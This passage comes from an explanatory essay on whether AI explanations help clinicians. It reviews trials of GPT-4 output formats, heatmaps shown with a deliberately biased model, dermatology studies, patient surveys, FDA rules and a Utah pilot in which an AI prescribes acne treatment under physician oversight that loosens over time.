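| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

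The ranges cover cases where the explanation itself was right and cases where it was wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, although it is the format closest to the differential diagnosis that doctors learn to write. Radiologists tended to accept the first diagnosis listed. In three of the seven cases where that diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diseases. Making the system's output look more like standard practice seems to have made it less useful here.

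Spitzer and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures support this compared with the list, but not compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% with almost no explanation. Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a bare diagnosis probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned that way.

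Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers statistically adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct. But it had no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. This comparison may understate the benefit to doctors because it leaves out the cases where the format changed whether the model was right.

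The groups were also small. The estimated advantage of reasoning over a bare diagnosis was 7.2 points, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.3 to 14.2. The cases were short and written, with no patient at risk, and GPT-4 was far behind the best models of 2026. Even so, the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The formula above shows that this can happen even when doctors reject most wrong advice.

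The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that asked its doctors which one they liked could easily have chosen the list.

### Heatmaps that failed to expose a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

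About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a colored overlay showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade publication, that her team had meant the irrelevant highlighting to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

| | Change in accuracy without a heatmap | Change in accuracy with a heatmap |
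|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians working without AI were right 73% of the time. Biased models lowered their accuracy, and heatmaps reversed only about 2 points of that drop, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant.

The radiology experiment gave doctors explanations that were easier to check. A doctor can compare a sentence such as "the chest X-ray shows less fluid than usual" with the X-ray, while a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the model but not what it found there. Radiologists also read scans for a living, whereas hospital clinicians may never have seen a heatmap. Finally, Jabbour's team deliberately introduced a consistent bias, while GPT-4 made its own mistakes on a minority of cases.

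The two results conflict less than they seem to. Neither experiment clearly showed that people were better at rejecting wrong advice with an explanation than with the advice alone. The heatmaps did not clearly help even though they correctly showed that the model was using irrelevant parts of the image.

Other trials of image explanations have found small benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an image explanation, but the second gain wasn't significant.

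Explanations that imitate specialists slightly improved the diagnosis of skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when the AI also explained itself in dermatologists' terms. The explanations helped 34 of them and made 20 worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that such explanations also raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. The added confidence is a hazard when the explanations make a doctor less accurate.

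Fluent explanations are riskier for people without medical training. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors for *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, later published in *Nature Medicine*. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article, explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, but also made them more likely to believe the AI when it was wrong. Judging such explanations takes some knowledge of skin conditions, and the effect was much weaker among the doctors, though it didn't disappear.

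### What patients and trainee doctors say

Many professionals assume that patients want explanations from medical AI. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, the jurors then voted for one of three imaginary systems.

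| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors did want explanations where people could use them. A rejected job applicant can learn from an explanation what to improve. A patient who has been matched with a kidney has less need to know why, and one juror compared the match to winning the lottery, where nobody cares about the order of the balls.

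The witnesses may have influenced the votes. Witnesses for the medical uses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those for the other uses were people who would operate the systems. The organizers also told the jurors how accurate each system was. A real hospital has to find this out, and explanations may be more useful when a system's accuracy is in doubt.

Surveys tend to find more support for explanations when they don't make people choose between explanations and accuracy. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries and found that they preferred explainable AI and wanted doctors to lead decisions. Participants in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) put accuracy first when they had to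 trade it off against interpretability.

But people forced to choose don't always put accuracy first. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of dermatology patients who chose between systems with different combinations of features. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of their preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. These percentages depend on how widely each feature varies among the options, so accuracy would look less important in a survey where every system was fairly accurate.

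For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults to find out what else might win patients' trust. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI examined a photograph of their rash. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the chance that people would choose it.

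| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| A clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 points |
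| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 points |

Ratings of trust followed almost the same pattern. Bracic and colleagues didn't vary whether the AI explained itself, so their survey can't show whether explanations matter more than these features. It suggests that patients will accept evidence of performance and oversight by other people as reasons to trust an AI. But people who learned that developers had trained the AI mostly on data from wealthy white men were no less likely to choose a visit than people who learned nothing about the data.

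Doctors in training are working out their own ways to check AI. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 general practice trainees in Germany, nearly all of whom used AI at least several times a week. Fourteen said that the decision remained theirs. Twelve compared the AI's answers with guidelines or other standard references, and nine relied on their own knowledge to spot mistakes. Several pointed out that relying on their own knowledge works only on subjects they already know.

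Nine trainees used AI to confirm a diagnosis they had already reached, partly because general practitioners often have no senior colleague to ask. Nine also described a false sense of security. If the breathless woman's doctor and a model have both read "heart failure" in the nurse's note, their agreement is weak evidence that she has it. Asking late may also make the model less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which suggestions improved general practitioners' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed their own ideas, but helped little afterwards. A wrong early suggestion could anchor the doctor, though, so the best time to ask probably depends on how accurate the model is.

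Eleven of the 17 volunteers feared that relying on AI would weaken their ability to think independently. The sample is small, and their fears don't show that anyone has lost skills. But if doctors need knowledge to reject wrong advice, a tool that reduced their knowledge would also make them worse at supervising it.

### Proof of results or reasons for a decision

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine shouldn't give up accuracy to get explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. They had good evidence that both drugs helped patients, and London thinks a similar standard should apply to AI. He argues that developers should show that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular task, and that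 hospitals should use it only for that task.

Convincing reasons have also misled doctors. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted sudden death. A randomized trial then found that more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the heartbeats, but only counting deaths showed that the drugs were dangerous. The MASAI screening trial applied the same kind of test to AI.

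In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues doubted that existing explanation methods could justify trust in a single decision. If a heatmap highlights part of a lung, a doctor can't tell whether the model reacted to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place, and will probably assume it used the signs a doctor would use. They thought explanations could still help developers look for faults across many patients, but that doctors should rely on thorough testing. The *JAMA* experiment, published two years later, supports their view of heatmaps. Their objection applies less directly to written reasoning, which names the finding, though that reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

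The usual reply is that average accuracy doesn't help the patient for whom the system is wrong. Van der Veer and colleagues describe the worry that people can't verify or contest a decision without reasons. Suppose a model's answer is that the breathless woman doesn't need a scan, and its written reasoning includes the claim that she has been active. She or her doctor could notice that she has just spent two weeks in bed and correct the mistake, without knowing whether the reasoning was a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

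This reply is right about factual errors, and it shows where the comparison with aspirin fails. Aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, but a model can become less accurate when it is used in a new hospital. A model's output is also about a particular patient, whose doctor may know something relevant that the model wasn't given. To act on that knowledge, the doctor needs to know which facts the model was given, as with the man in Meehl's example who had just broken his leg. A list of those facts might be enough, and would be easier to check than a persuasive argument.

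London still has the better case that testing a model properly should come before explaining its outputs. The experiments give little reason to think that doctors can make up for inadequate testing by reading explanations.

### Rules based on reasons and on track records

US law gives some weight to each answer. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyzes medical images can't use this exemption, even if it gives a clear explanation of its results. A program that read the breathless woman's notes and suggested a clot might qualify, but one that read her CT scan would not.

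The FDA, which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It kept the requirement for independent review but added that it didn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions. This makes the doctor's review more important, because the software may not show an alternative that would prompt the doctor to reconsider.

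The exemption depends on what doctors can review, but the experiments suggest that they won't catch every error in it. Software outside the exemption may have to go through the FDA, which looks at evidence of safety and performance. The FDA's process is closer to London's standard, though developers often need to show only that a product is equivalent to one already on the market, without running a trial to see whether patients do better.

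Utah is testing a system that earns its independence. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how oversight loosens:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
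2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

A record with no errors would be only partly reassuring. If physicians found no bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients with no bad prescriptions, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500.

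These reviews also measure whether a physician agrees with the prescription, not whether the patient's skin gets better. That may be acceptable for acne, where a patient whose cream doesn't work can come back. A similar scheme for breathless patients would need many more cases and follow-up on each patient.
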